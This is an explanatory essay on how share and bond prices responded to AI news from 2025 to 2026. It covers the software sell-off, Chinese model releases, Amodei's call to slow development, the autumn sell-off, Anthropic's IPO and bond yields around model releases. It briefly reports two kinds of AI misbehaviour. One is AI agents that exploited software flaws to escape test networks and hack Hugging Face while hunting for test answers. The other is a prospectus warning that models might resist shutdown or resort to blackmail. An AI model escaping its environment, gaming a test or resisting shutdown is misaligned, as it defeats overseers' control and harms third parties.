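Option prices show how much dispersion traders expect. The exchange operator Cboe publishes an index of expected dispersion for the S&P 500 over the next 30 days:

expected dispersion = √(average variance of single shares − variance of the index)

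Variance is volatility squared. The index's volatility comes from the VIX, which measures how much movement option prices imply for the S&P 500. All figures are annual percentages.

Xu's *Week of 7/13/2026* (2026) reports that expected dispersion reached 47 in early July 2026, its highest in six years, while the VIX was about 15. By the formula, average single-share volatility was therefore √(47² + 15²), or about 49. These figures imply that in one month the index typically moves about 4%, while a share's return typically differs from the index's by about 14 percentage points. Axios' *How AI explains recent stock market weirdness* (2026) puts single-share volatility above 50 during July, compared with an average of about 32 over the previous decade. It had last been that high during the tariff scare of April 2025 and the worst of the pandemic, but index volatility had also jumped then.

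High dispersion does not guarantee a calm index. Mittra (2025), in *Introducing the S&P 500 Realized Dispersion Indices*, notes that dispersion peaked during the crash of October 1987 and when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. In 1987 the American market lost about a fifth of its value in one day, so dispersion can also be high because shares are falling by very different amounts. In 2008 and 2020, by contrast, most shares moved in the same direction.

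The measure also does not identify a cause. Expected dispersion usually rises before companies report their earnings, although Xu found that it had also kept rising after the previous round of reports. Hedge funds had bet heavily on a calm index and volatile shares by selling options on the index and buying options on single companies. Those trades would themselves lower the index's implied volatility and raise that of the companies. The reading of 47 therefore probably overstates how far investors' views of different companies had diverged.

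### The software sell-off

Shares in software companies fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a March 2026 review by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

Some of the losses followed bad news from the companies themselves. In late January, Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value in one day after its cloud growth slowed, which made investors more anxious about its spending on AI. Shares of the business software companies ServiceNow and SAP fell 10% and 15% after disappointing results. The Los Angeles Times' *AI fear grips Wall Street* also describes a series of product launches. A Google tool that creates digital worlds from short prompts hurt video-game shares, and a work assistant from Anthropic hurt software shares.

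Anthropic's legal tool followed in early February. Los Angeles Times' *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* reports that the announcement had four paragraphs and that hardly anyone thought the tool would transform legal work on its own. Investors were more worried that similar tools for sales, marketing or finance would come next. That week 164 companies in software, financial services and asset management lost $611 billion of market value. Thomson Reuters fell 20%, its steepest weekly drop ever. A large fund of software shares lost 12% from Monday to Thursday and regained 3.5% on Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Wild Stock Swings Keep Favorite Wall Street Option Trade Humming* (2026).

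The losses were very large for the companies concerned but small relative to the market. The $611 billion lost equals 0.9% of the $67.77 trillion of shares that American households alone owned at the end of 2025.

Shares in more industries fell within days. NDTV Profit reports that insurance brokers fell after the launch of a program tied to OpenAI, and wealth managers after one from a little-known startup. Logistics companies fell after an announcement by a former karaoke company with quarterly revenue under $2 million. The Citrini scenario and IBM's fall came later in the month.

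The S&P 500 nevertheless lost only 0.9% in February, and an index of smaller American companies gained 0.7%, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026). On 12 February, however, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt (Choe, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, 2026). The BIS found that the index's volatility rose over the period, that the volatility of individual shares rose far more, and that expected dispersion also rose.

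Most of the gains that offset the losses of companies hurt by AI came from companies other than AI's winners. Banks, energy companies, industrial firms and makers of household goods led the market, and the BIS attributes the banks' gains to rising profits in a resilient economy. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, which were building the data centres, lost nearly $1.5 trillion of market value in about two weeks, according to NDTV Profit. They planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, and investors doubted that the companies would recover the money soon.

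The fear that AI will displace companies and the fear that it won't pay off can both be true if AI becomes so cheap that it takes software companies' sales without repaying the owners of data centres. Julia Wang, an investment officer at Nomura, disagreed, saying that the two fears "can't be true at the same time".

### Private lenders

The sell-off also reached companies that had lent to software firms. Private credit funds lend directly to businesses, doing work that banks once did. According to the BIS, their loans to firms that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct lending.

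Most of these funds disclose little, so the BIS looked at business development companies, which make similar loans but have publicly traded shares. Their shares fell by about 10% on average while software shares fell almost 30%. From October, the lenders with the most software loans did about five percentage points worse than those with the fewest. This is good evidence that investors saw the threat to software firms as a threat to their lenders too, although the two groups of lenders may have differed in other ways. In early February, more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies fell within four weeks to prices that suggest serious doubt about repayment.

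Lenders should lose less than shareholders, because a company's shares can become worthless before its lenders lose any money. If a tenth of the software loans defaulted and lenders recovered half the money, they would lose 5% of those loans, or about 1% of all direct lending. A loss of that size would hurt some funds but be unlikely to cause a stock market crash unless the funds had borrowed heavily. A stock index contains no loans, so these losses affect it only when they lower a listed lender's share price.

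### Offsetting among software companies

A sector average can hide as much as a whole-market index. Hargreaves Lansdown's *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven "SaaSpocalypse"?* calculates that the average software share in the S&P 500 fell 27% from the end of 2025 to its low on 10 April 2026. The S&P 500 was down 7% at its lowest point, and the war in the Middle East that began in early March probably caused some of that fall. The average software share later regained about 94% of its loss.

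Companies fared very differently, though that recovery looks like evidence of an overreaction. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose 66% over the year as AI gave their customers more to protect, while Salesforce and Adobe lost more than 30% and Intuit lost 58%, according to UDN's *AI行情風水輪流轉…半導體失寵 軟體股反而略勝一籌*.

Hargreaves Lansdown also found that the median software share had dropped from 26.6 times forecast profits to about 17 times, and infers that rising profit forecasts drove much of the rebound. But this inference combines an average return with a median valuation. Gains in cybersecurity shares raise the average a lot but barely affect the median, so the typical software share may still be well below its starting price. In February, MSCI found investors acting as if AI would hurt every software company. They now seem to expect it to hurt only some.

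### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two equal falls in an index can also come from different beliefs about AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) compares the market's response to two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Both were nearly as good as the best models available at the time. The table gives the change in closing prices over the days when investors seem to have reacted.

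| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

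DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's older GPT-4. If good AI needed so little computing, technology companies were planning to buy too many chips. Nvidia's 17% fall is consistent with investors believing this, and so are the small gains at Amazon and Meta, which buy huge numbers of chips. Most of the evidence for R1's low cost came from DeepSeek, and later analyses questioned it.

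Moonshot made no such claim about Kimi K3. It charged $15 per million tokens of output, half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. Investors therefore learned that one more company could supply an excellent model at roughly the going price, which was bad news for companies that sold similar models and not much else. They learned little about how many chips AI needs.

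Zhipu was one of those companies. Before K3, it had the highest-scoring model that anyone could download. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models, but their shares hardly moved, and Taboga points out that they have many other businesses and millions of customers.

The contrast between the two episodes is weaker than the table suggests. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so R1 may have been just as bad for small Chinese developers without affecting any share prices. The returns for R1 also cover one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's, while those for K3 cover two. Because Taboga reports raw returns, the table doesn't show how unusual a 35% fall was for a share listed as recently as Zhipu's. The difference in Nvidia's returns is the strongest part of the comparison.

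The S&P 500 fell equally both times partly because chip makers' weight in it had changed. Chip makers made up 19% of the index in mid-2026, so a 5.8% fall in their shares would lower it by 1.1%. If they made up only 10%, their shares would have to fall 11% to have the same effect. Investors could therefore have been much less worried about chips in July 2026 than in January 2025 and still have caused a similar fall in the index. Zhipu's loss didn't directly affect the index, because the S&P 500 doesn't include Chinese companies like it.

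Other news affected both episodes, including company earnings reports. In July 2026 investors had already been selling chip shares for two weeks, and the war between the United States and Iran was flaring up again. Axios adds that oil prices rose that month, that bond yields climbed after a press conference by the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, and that the hedge fund Situational Awareness was being forced to sell. Taboga warns that such news could have hidden part of a model release's effect as easily as exaggerated it, so the falls in the table are not upper limits on that effect.

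Axios also gives a different account of July, in which investors feared that cheaper Chinese models would take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. K3 fits that description poorly, judging by Taboga's cost figures. But investors had two days to react, and many may have compared advertised prices without checking how many tokens each model used.

### Chip demand after the releases

Demand for chips kept growing after both releases. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, three months before the R1 sell-off, and $57.0 billion in the same quarter a year later. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 (*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

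A more efficient model needs fewer chips for each answer, but people may ask for so many more answers that total demand for chips rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Taboga estimates that OpenRouter, which passes requests to different AI models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens a week at R1's release and 58 trillion in July 2026, about 109 times as many. If the computing needed for each token had fallen 27-fold, which is the gap between R1's price and OpenAI's, that traffic would still have required about four times as many chips. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the increase in AI use because the company itself was growing, but Nvidia's sales also suggest that demand for chips rose.

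The release of K3 even exposed a shortage of computing. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all.

Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected weaker demand for chips were therefore wrong about the next 21 months. Their reasoning was sound but incomplete, because they didn't account for how much more AI people would use once it became cheaper.

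### When losses stop cancelling

Chip makers' shares fell in November 2026 despite record sales. On 5 November the chip index was briefly down by more than 10%, and technology shares were heading for their worst day since June, according to Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026). UDN links the month's falls partly to the American midterm elections, after which investors worried that politicians would slow the construction of data centres. Institutions sold chip shares and bought software shares, but not enough to keep the market level, and the Nasdaq 100 fell to more than 20% below its recent peak.

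When chip makers make up 19% of the S&P 500, a 10% fall in their shares lowers the index by 1.9%. Software companies with a 10% weight would have to gain 19% the same day to offset that. The index can therefore stay calm much more easily during a collapse in software shares than during one in chip shares.

A calm index is therefore better evidence about some AI risks than others. Policy risk and financing risk fall on chip makers and hyperscalers, whose shares carry so much weight that a serious scare would probably move the index. Displacement risk falls on companies with smaller weights, so the index could stay level even if investors gave up on the whole legal publishing industry.

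By late November, the software and chip sectors of the S&P 500 were both slightly down for the year. Before then, investors had sold software stocks and bought chip stocks, then reversed both trades. Comparing only the start of January with the end of November would miss these moves.

### What a flat index leaves out

Goldman Sachs analysts quoted by Axios expect AI to move the whole market only if investors begin to doubt that it will increase companies' total revenue. On that view, a flat index reflects a belief that AI will redistribute profits among listed companies without much changing the companies' combined value. That is a strong belief, because AI might automate most office work.

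A flat index doesn't prove that investors expect AI merely to move profits from one company to another. In February 2026, good news for banks and energy companies kept the index nearly level while AI fears lowered the value of both software firms and hyperscalers. A more informative test would add up the changes in value at companies affected by AI, after removing the effects of interest rates, oil prices and other news. A total near zero would suggest that investors did expect such a shift. But AI may affect nearly every company, so the result would depend on which ones a researcher included.

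The index also excluded some of the winners. Anthropic was still private in February 2026, so the S&P 500 reflected losses at the companies Anthropic's tools threatened, but reflected Anthropic's gains only through shareholders such as Amazon and Alphabet. By 25 November, Anthropic's shares were trading publicly, and they rose on a day when AI infrastructure shares fell (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

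The largest omission is wages, since share prices depend on profits. Imagine an economy that pays $60 in wages and $10 in profits to the owners of listed companies, with the rest going to everyone else. AI then allows employers to cut wages by $5. If share prices move in proportion to profits, the effect on the index depends on who gets the $5:

| Who gains the $5 | Wages | Profits of listed companies | Change in the index |
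|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of listed companies | $55 | $15 | +50% |
| Owners of private companies | $55 | $10 | 0% |
| Customers, through lower prices | $55 | $10 | 0% |

In every row, workers lose a twelfth of their wages and the index doesn't fall. Workers are best off in the last row because they are also customers. These results depend on the assumption that whoever gains the money spends or invests it. If they didn't, companies would sell less and profits would fall, which is how the Citrini scenario produces a crash.

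Something like the case in the first row may already have happened on a small scale. After ChatGPT's launch, shares in companies with exposed staff did well while job openings and pay for such staff fell. In Chen's hedging model, too, the index rises when households become more afraid of losing income to AI.

Some companies depend heavily on other people's wages. Banks need borrowers who can repay their mortgages, and restaurants near offices need customers with jobs. If investors expected AI to cut office workers' pay sharply, these companies' shares should do worse than the rest of the market, even when the index is flat. Bank shares were among the best performers in the months to February 2026, while software shares were collapsing. Most investors probably did not expect mass unemployment among people with large mortgages at that time, although the banks' rising profits could have outweighed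 some fear of it.

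## How shares react to warnings and proposed limits on AI

New products, cheap models and disappointing sales have moved AI shares far more often than news about danger. One exception was "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on Saturday 12 September 2026. He asked for stronger safety measures and slower development of the most capable models. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported him, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. Investors could first trade on the news on Monday.

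### Monday 14 September 2026

In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reported that the Philadelphia index of chip makers was down almost 6% by mid-morning in New York, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%.

Three things unrelated to Amodei could each have lowered share prices that morning. Oil was above $108 a barrel because of the conflict in the Middle East, and the ten-year government bond yield touched 5% for the first time since 2023. Traders also saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

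However, oil and bond yields came back down during the day, and chip shares did not recover. The table combines Roytburg's morning figures with those in RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026) and 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026).

| | Morning | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia chip index | almost −6% | −5.9% |
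| Nvidia | more than −3% | −3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3% at its lowest | −0.6% |
| Brent crude oil | nearly $110 | $105.68 |
| Ten-year bond yield | 5.00% | 4.96% |

The ten-year yield ended slightly lower than on Friday, so higher long-term interest rates can't explain the chip makers' losses. Oil, which RTTNews mostly credits for the market's fall and partial recovery, plausibly explains the moves in the market as a whole, but it doesn't explain why investors would sell Nvidia and buy Adobe. An index of American software shares rose 3.3%. The S&P 500's communication-services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.8%, so those two companies probably kept their morning gains.

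A credible limit on AI would be expected to lower chip makers' share prices and raise those of software companies. A cheaper model, higher interest rates or a new fear of extinction would not be expected to produce this combination.

The S&P 500 lost only 0.48%. Chip makers made up 19% of the index at the end of June. If they fell 4% on average, which is between Nvidia's loss and Micron's 5.25%, they alone lowered the index by almost 0.8%, so its other members must have risen slightly as a group.

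### Why some of the biggest spenders gained

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell data-centre equipment far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. The hyperscalers could stop building and collect the profits from what they already own.

Suppose a hyperscaler takes in $150 billion of cash a year and spends $140 billion of it on data centres. If it cuts that spending to $100 billion, the cash left over rises from $10 billion to $50 billion, and its suppliers lose $40 billion of sales.

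Spending less makes a company more valuable only if the cancelled data centres would have been worth less than they cost. The gains at Alphabet and Meta therefore suggest that investors thought some of the construction was wasteful, or that each company was building partly because its rivals were. An industry-wide slowdown would let them all stop at once. A strict enough limit could also have hurt them by leaving existing data centres idle, but investors apparently expected it to reduce new construction instead.

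Losses further up the supply chain fit the same explanation. ASML, which makes machines for chip factories, fell 7.3%, and the German equipment maker Aixtron fell 11.2%, both much more than Nvidia. Equipment makers are the most exposed to slower growth because their sales depend on how much chip output increases. If output rises from 100 to 110 units instead of 120, factories need half as many new machines, even though chip sales are still growing.

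Amazon doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also a big builder and its shares were down 1.6% that morning. There is also another explanation for Meta's gain. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. Software companies might benefit in the same way. Ives didn't think spending on chips was in danger, but the investors selling chip shares evidently disagreed.

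Investors had little evidence that a slowdown was coming. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Asked the AI Industry to Slow Down* (2026) points out that the essay contained no call to buy fewer chips. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. But investors didn't need to be certain of a slowdown for shares to fall. If a real one would cut chip makers' value by 30%, a 5.9% fall requires its probability to rise by only about 20 percentage points.

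### What the day says about catastrophe

The small fall in the index implies that investors' fear of extinction rose little, if at all. By Gormsen and Lazarus's estimates, a lasting rise of one percentage point in the annual risk of extinction would lower American share prices by about 20%. Even if such fear caused the entire 0.48% fall, the risk investors perceived would have risen by only 0.024 percentage points, or about one chance in 4,000 a year.

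Investors may still have taken the danger seriously. The bad news was that the head of a leading AI company thought the risk was serious enough to act on, but the support of his rivals also made action more likely. Before the essay, an investor might have put the extinction hazard at 1% a year. Afterwards, she might put it at 1.2% without a slowdown and 0.8% with one. If she considers the two equally likely, her average is still 1%, so she has no reason to sell the index.

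A warning with no proposed remedy would be a better test, and there had been some the week before. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Nvidia's shares fell about 5% that week, more than they did on the Monday after Amodei's essay. But a high inflation figure also came out that Friday, and one company's losses are not evidence of what investors expect about extinction. The S&P 500 ended the week less than 2% below its record. Forecasts like the colleague's had been public for years, so investors who took them seriously had little to revise, and those who dismissed them may have continued to do so.

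### The next two weeks

The Federal Reserve raised rates that week, but by Friday 18 September the Nasdaq was 0.7% above its level before the essay. On Monday the 21st it closed at a record, 3% above its pre-essay level. STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026) reports that chip makers led the rally and attributes it partly to falling oil prices and bond yields.

Investors who had sold chip shares because they expected a slowdown may have bought them back after deciding that none was coming. Cheaper oil would have helped shares anyway. A week later, shares were falling again as the ten-year yield reached 5.23%, its highest since 2007, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026). On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of existential risks to humanity. Nvidia's shares rose because the company had announced a huge share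 buyback.

### Earlier warnings, bills and incidents

The effect of earlier safety news on share prices is harder to test. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter was dated 22 March, the day the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and less than two weeks after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. A researcher could compare chip makers with software firms to remove some of the effect of this other news, but less AI profit was at stake then.

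On 30 May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time the same day, less than a week after the company forecast a jump in sales. The statement proposed no limit on spending, so even investors who fully agreed with it had no particular reason to sell chip shares.

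California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on Sunday 29 September 2024. The veto has a precise date, but its effect on a large listed company's share price was probably too small to detect. If complying had cost a company $100 million a year forever, the present value of that cost at a discount rate of 8% would be $1.25 billion, or 0.06% of a company worth $2 trillion. The veto could have visibly raised the company's shares only if investors had feared something much larger, such as lawsuits after a disaster or stricter laws elsewhere.

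President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 seems to have affected share prices. Kris Shen found that shares in the companies that talked most about AI did worse than others afterwards, but this is only one event.

Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had used previously unknown software flaws to escape their test networks while looking for answers to a test. Other laboratories disclosed similar cases over the following months, including some involving government websites.

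The S&P 500 set a record on 13 August, about three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so any effect on the whole market was either small or soon outweighed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most responsible, were private then and had no stock price that could fall. Some listed companies might have gained. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted in September that cybersecurity would be one of the next big uses of AI, because customers would need AI to defend themselves against AI. An event study of the incidents should therefore examine security firms separately. If their shares rose while others did not move, investors probably expected more hacking but had not concluded that society was in danger.

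### The autumn sell-off

The whole market fell two months after Amodei's essay. The Nasdaq 100 had reached its highest close on 6 October. In the week ending 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite lost 10%, its worst week since March 2020. The S&P 500 fell for seven days in a row and ended at 6,910.42, more than 10% below its record, according to Arab48's *ما أسباب الهبوط الكبير في أسهم "وول ستريت"؟* (2026), which uses Reuters data.

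The table compares the last day of that week with 14 September, the first trading day after the slowdown call. The September figures for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are from the morning, and the others are closing prices.

| | 14 September | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −3.7% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −13.8% |
| AMD | −4.4% | about −13% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | −3% |
| Meta | +1.4% | about −6% |
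| Amazon | −1.6% | about −4% |

Chip makers did worst on both days. Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips had risen in September on the prospect of spending less, but in November Microsoft and Amazon fell roughly as much as the market and Meta fell more. Cancelling a data centre before work starts saves a company money but doesn't recover what it has already spent on others, and by November investors were doubting that those investments would pay off.

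WXXI News' *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists several other causes. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates, which made borrowing more expensive for AI companies. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and slower data-centre expansion. Huang had resigned from Nvidia over a personal scandal. According to Arab48, Reuters also reported that American regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting.

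### Why it was mainly financing risk

Investors started selling over worries about debt, before the election and Huang's resignation. CoreWeave borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out the computing power. Its shares fell about 24% in the week ending 16 October. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* blamed such companies' use of borrowed money and new shares, instead of cash from customers, to pay for construction.

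Fund managers gave similar reasons. Bank of America surveyed 169 of them between 6 and 12 November, after the election. According to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech* (2026), 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest extreme risk to markets, and 31% named trouble with the hyperscalers' debts. A record proportion thought companies were investing too much. The percentage expecting a hyperscaler to announce spending cuts within six months rose from 30% to 52% in a month.

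The same managers were optimistic about nearly everything else. Only 3% expected a recession, and they held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. They were selling technology shares at the fastest rate since 2006 but did not seem to be preparing for an economy-wide disaster. The survey is weaker evidence about extinction, because managers asked about risks to markets may not think of it.

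Bond prices support what the managers said. According to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the European Central Bank found that investors were demanding a larger interest premium from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. If investors had feared only a limit on new construction, they might have considered those bonds safer, since the hyperscalers would need to borrow less.

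The central bank also pointed out that much of the debt will outlast the chips it paid for. If a company borrows for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five, it must repay or refinance half the loan after the chips have stopped earning money. Most hyperscalers now spend more than their businesses bring in, so they depend on lenders' continued confidence.

Rising interest rates do not seem to explain the fall in share prices well. On 28 September the ten-year yield was 5.23% and the S&P 500 stood at 7,683.69. Croucher (2026) notes in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the yield was near 5% in the worst week of November. The index still finished 10% lower. If nothing else had changed, lower long-term yields should have raised share prices. High rates did make AI companies' debts harder to service, but this is again a financing risk.

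Policy risk is harder to separate from financing risk. A politician who blocks a half-built data centre leaves its owner with a loan and nothing to rent out, so the election could have increased financing risk. Investors had been worrying about debt for weeks, which suggests that the election added to an existing fear. It is impossible to tell from these prices how much it added, because Huang resigned in the same month.

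Some of the fall was probably specific to Nvidia. Its shares lost 23% in the week even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, then jumped on Monday 23 November when the board reinstated Huang. His return didn't change the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Croucher argues that one company's crisis can't explain losses across the market. But Nvidia also invests in its customers and has backed their loans, so doubts about its management could spread to companies that depend on its money.

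A fear of extinction also does not easily explain the unequal losses. The Dow Jones index fell 1.9% on 20 November, and Nvidia fell seven times as much. Such a fear would most affect the shares of companies whose profits lie far in the future, but there is no reason it would especially affect companies with heavy debts or a missing chief executive.

One survey does show concern about danger from AI models. The Federal Reserve reported in November that 87% of the contacts it surveyed considered AI a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. They meant cyberattacks as well as complicated debts and disappointing profits (Schroeder, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, 2026). The share who named cyberattacks rose from 20% to 43%, but only 23 people responded, so 43% is ten people (Mint, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*, 2026). The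 survey took place in September and October, after a summer of hacking by AI agents, and it is a small sign that the incidents changed professional opinion about one kind of harm.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in the middle of the sell-off. A company that does this must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic's public filing had 335 pages, 93 of them about risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and had listed in June, had 38 pages about risks in its filing.

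Anthropic warned in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it great autonomy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also said its models might develop faster than it could evaluate or safeguard them, and that a serious accident with any company's model could damage the whole industry by provoking public anger and new rules.

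CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights two further warnings. The first is that models might resist being shut down or resort to blackmail to stay in operation. The second is that a catastrophe could cause so much harm that the world's insurers together might be unable to cover it. This second warning is unusual for a prospectus and is directly relevant to a share's value, because shareholders would bear any uninsured losses, up to the whole value of the company.

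The 93 pages are not a reliable measure of what Anthropic believes. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because an investor who was warned will find it harder to sue. The filing also gives no probability of catastrophe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business matter. He thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not do most of what Amodei proposed on slowing development unless the rest of the industry does too.

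Investors wanted seven times as many Anthropic shares as were for sale, despite the warnings in its IPO filing. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research may have explained why when he told the Los Angeles Times (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) that the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing. A buyer can also believe every warning and still want the shares if the price is low enough or if the alternatives would be just as worthless after a catastrophe.

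### A listed AI developer

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They closed at $97.17 on Thursday 19 November, which valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, and dropped to $88.91 on Friday. An investment manager quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO* called Anthropic "the most transparent real-time signal of the AI risk trade". By "risk trade" he meant investors' appetite for AI shares, not the danger of AI.

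Anthropic's listing weakens the objection that the most important developers are private. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, investors could revalue Anthropic's suppliers and competitors, but Anthropic itself had no public share price. If he does so again, the change in its share price can show whether investors expect a slowdown to cost the company more in lost sales than it saves in computing.

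His company's share price will be hard to interpret for some time, though. An event study with an estimation window of 120 trading days won't be possible until about May 2027. Early prices are also set less freely than later ones, because Morgan Stanley is responsible for supporting the shares after the sale, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026). The shares fell no lower than $83.00 on Friday, possibly because of that support or because investors liked the original price.

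The founders' control of Anthropic also makes its share price harder to interpret. According to thezvi, a single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could choose safety over profit and outside shareholders couldn't stop them. If Anthropic delays a model and its shares fall 5%, investors may have learned that the model is dangerous, or only that the founders are willing to give up more revenue than expected.

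Anthropic's stock listing adds no information about investors' fear of extinction. Anthropic also has bonds, and thezvi points out that its shares and bonds would do equally badly if AI killed everyone. Comparing their prices can therefore show whether investors fear bankruptcy or regulation, but hardly whether they fear extinction.

Anthropic's shares should be a more useful guide to investors' expectations after a serious accident involving a rival's model. The shares would rise if investors expected customers to move to Anthropic, but fall if they expected the public anger and sweeping rules that the prospectus describes, even though Anthropic had done nothing wrong. A fall in chip makers' shares would help confirm the second explanation, because customers who only switch developers still need about as many chips.

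## Whether government bonds support the reading of a calm market

If investors thought AI would only move profits from one company to another, a new AI model would give them no reason to pay more or less for an American government bond. Bonds are also easier to interpret than shares because their payments are fixed, so as long as investors trust the government to pay, only the discount factor can move a bond's price.

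Investors usually quote bond prices as yields. The yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond until it pays. A bond that pays $1 in 20 years and nothing before then yields 4% at a price of 45.6 cents and 3.9% at 46.5 cents. So when the yield falls by ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), the bond's owner gains about 2%.

### Yields around 30 model releases

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi study American bond yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four laboratories most often appeared near the top of a public ranking of language models. The releases fall on 30 dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

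On average, yields fell around releases, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved similarly, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression:

change in yield on a given day = sum of the effects of all nearby releases + other news

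A day five days after one release and twelve days before another counts towards both the "five days after" and "twelve days before" effects. Adding up the effects for all the days around a release gives the total change in yield.

To see whether chance could explain the result, one test replaces the real dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the regression 5,000 times. A second test keeps the real dates but shifts the bond data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories rushing out a model because a rival has just released one, but it leaves out the releases after early July 2025.

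The table gives the probability of a change at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once. Values below 0.05 are usually considered statistically significant.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasters expected general AI sooner | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
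| Same 17 | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasters expected it later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Same 13 | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

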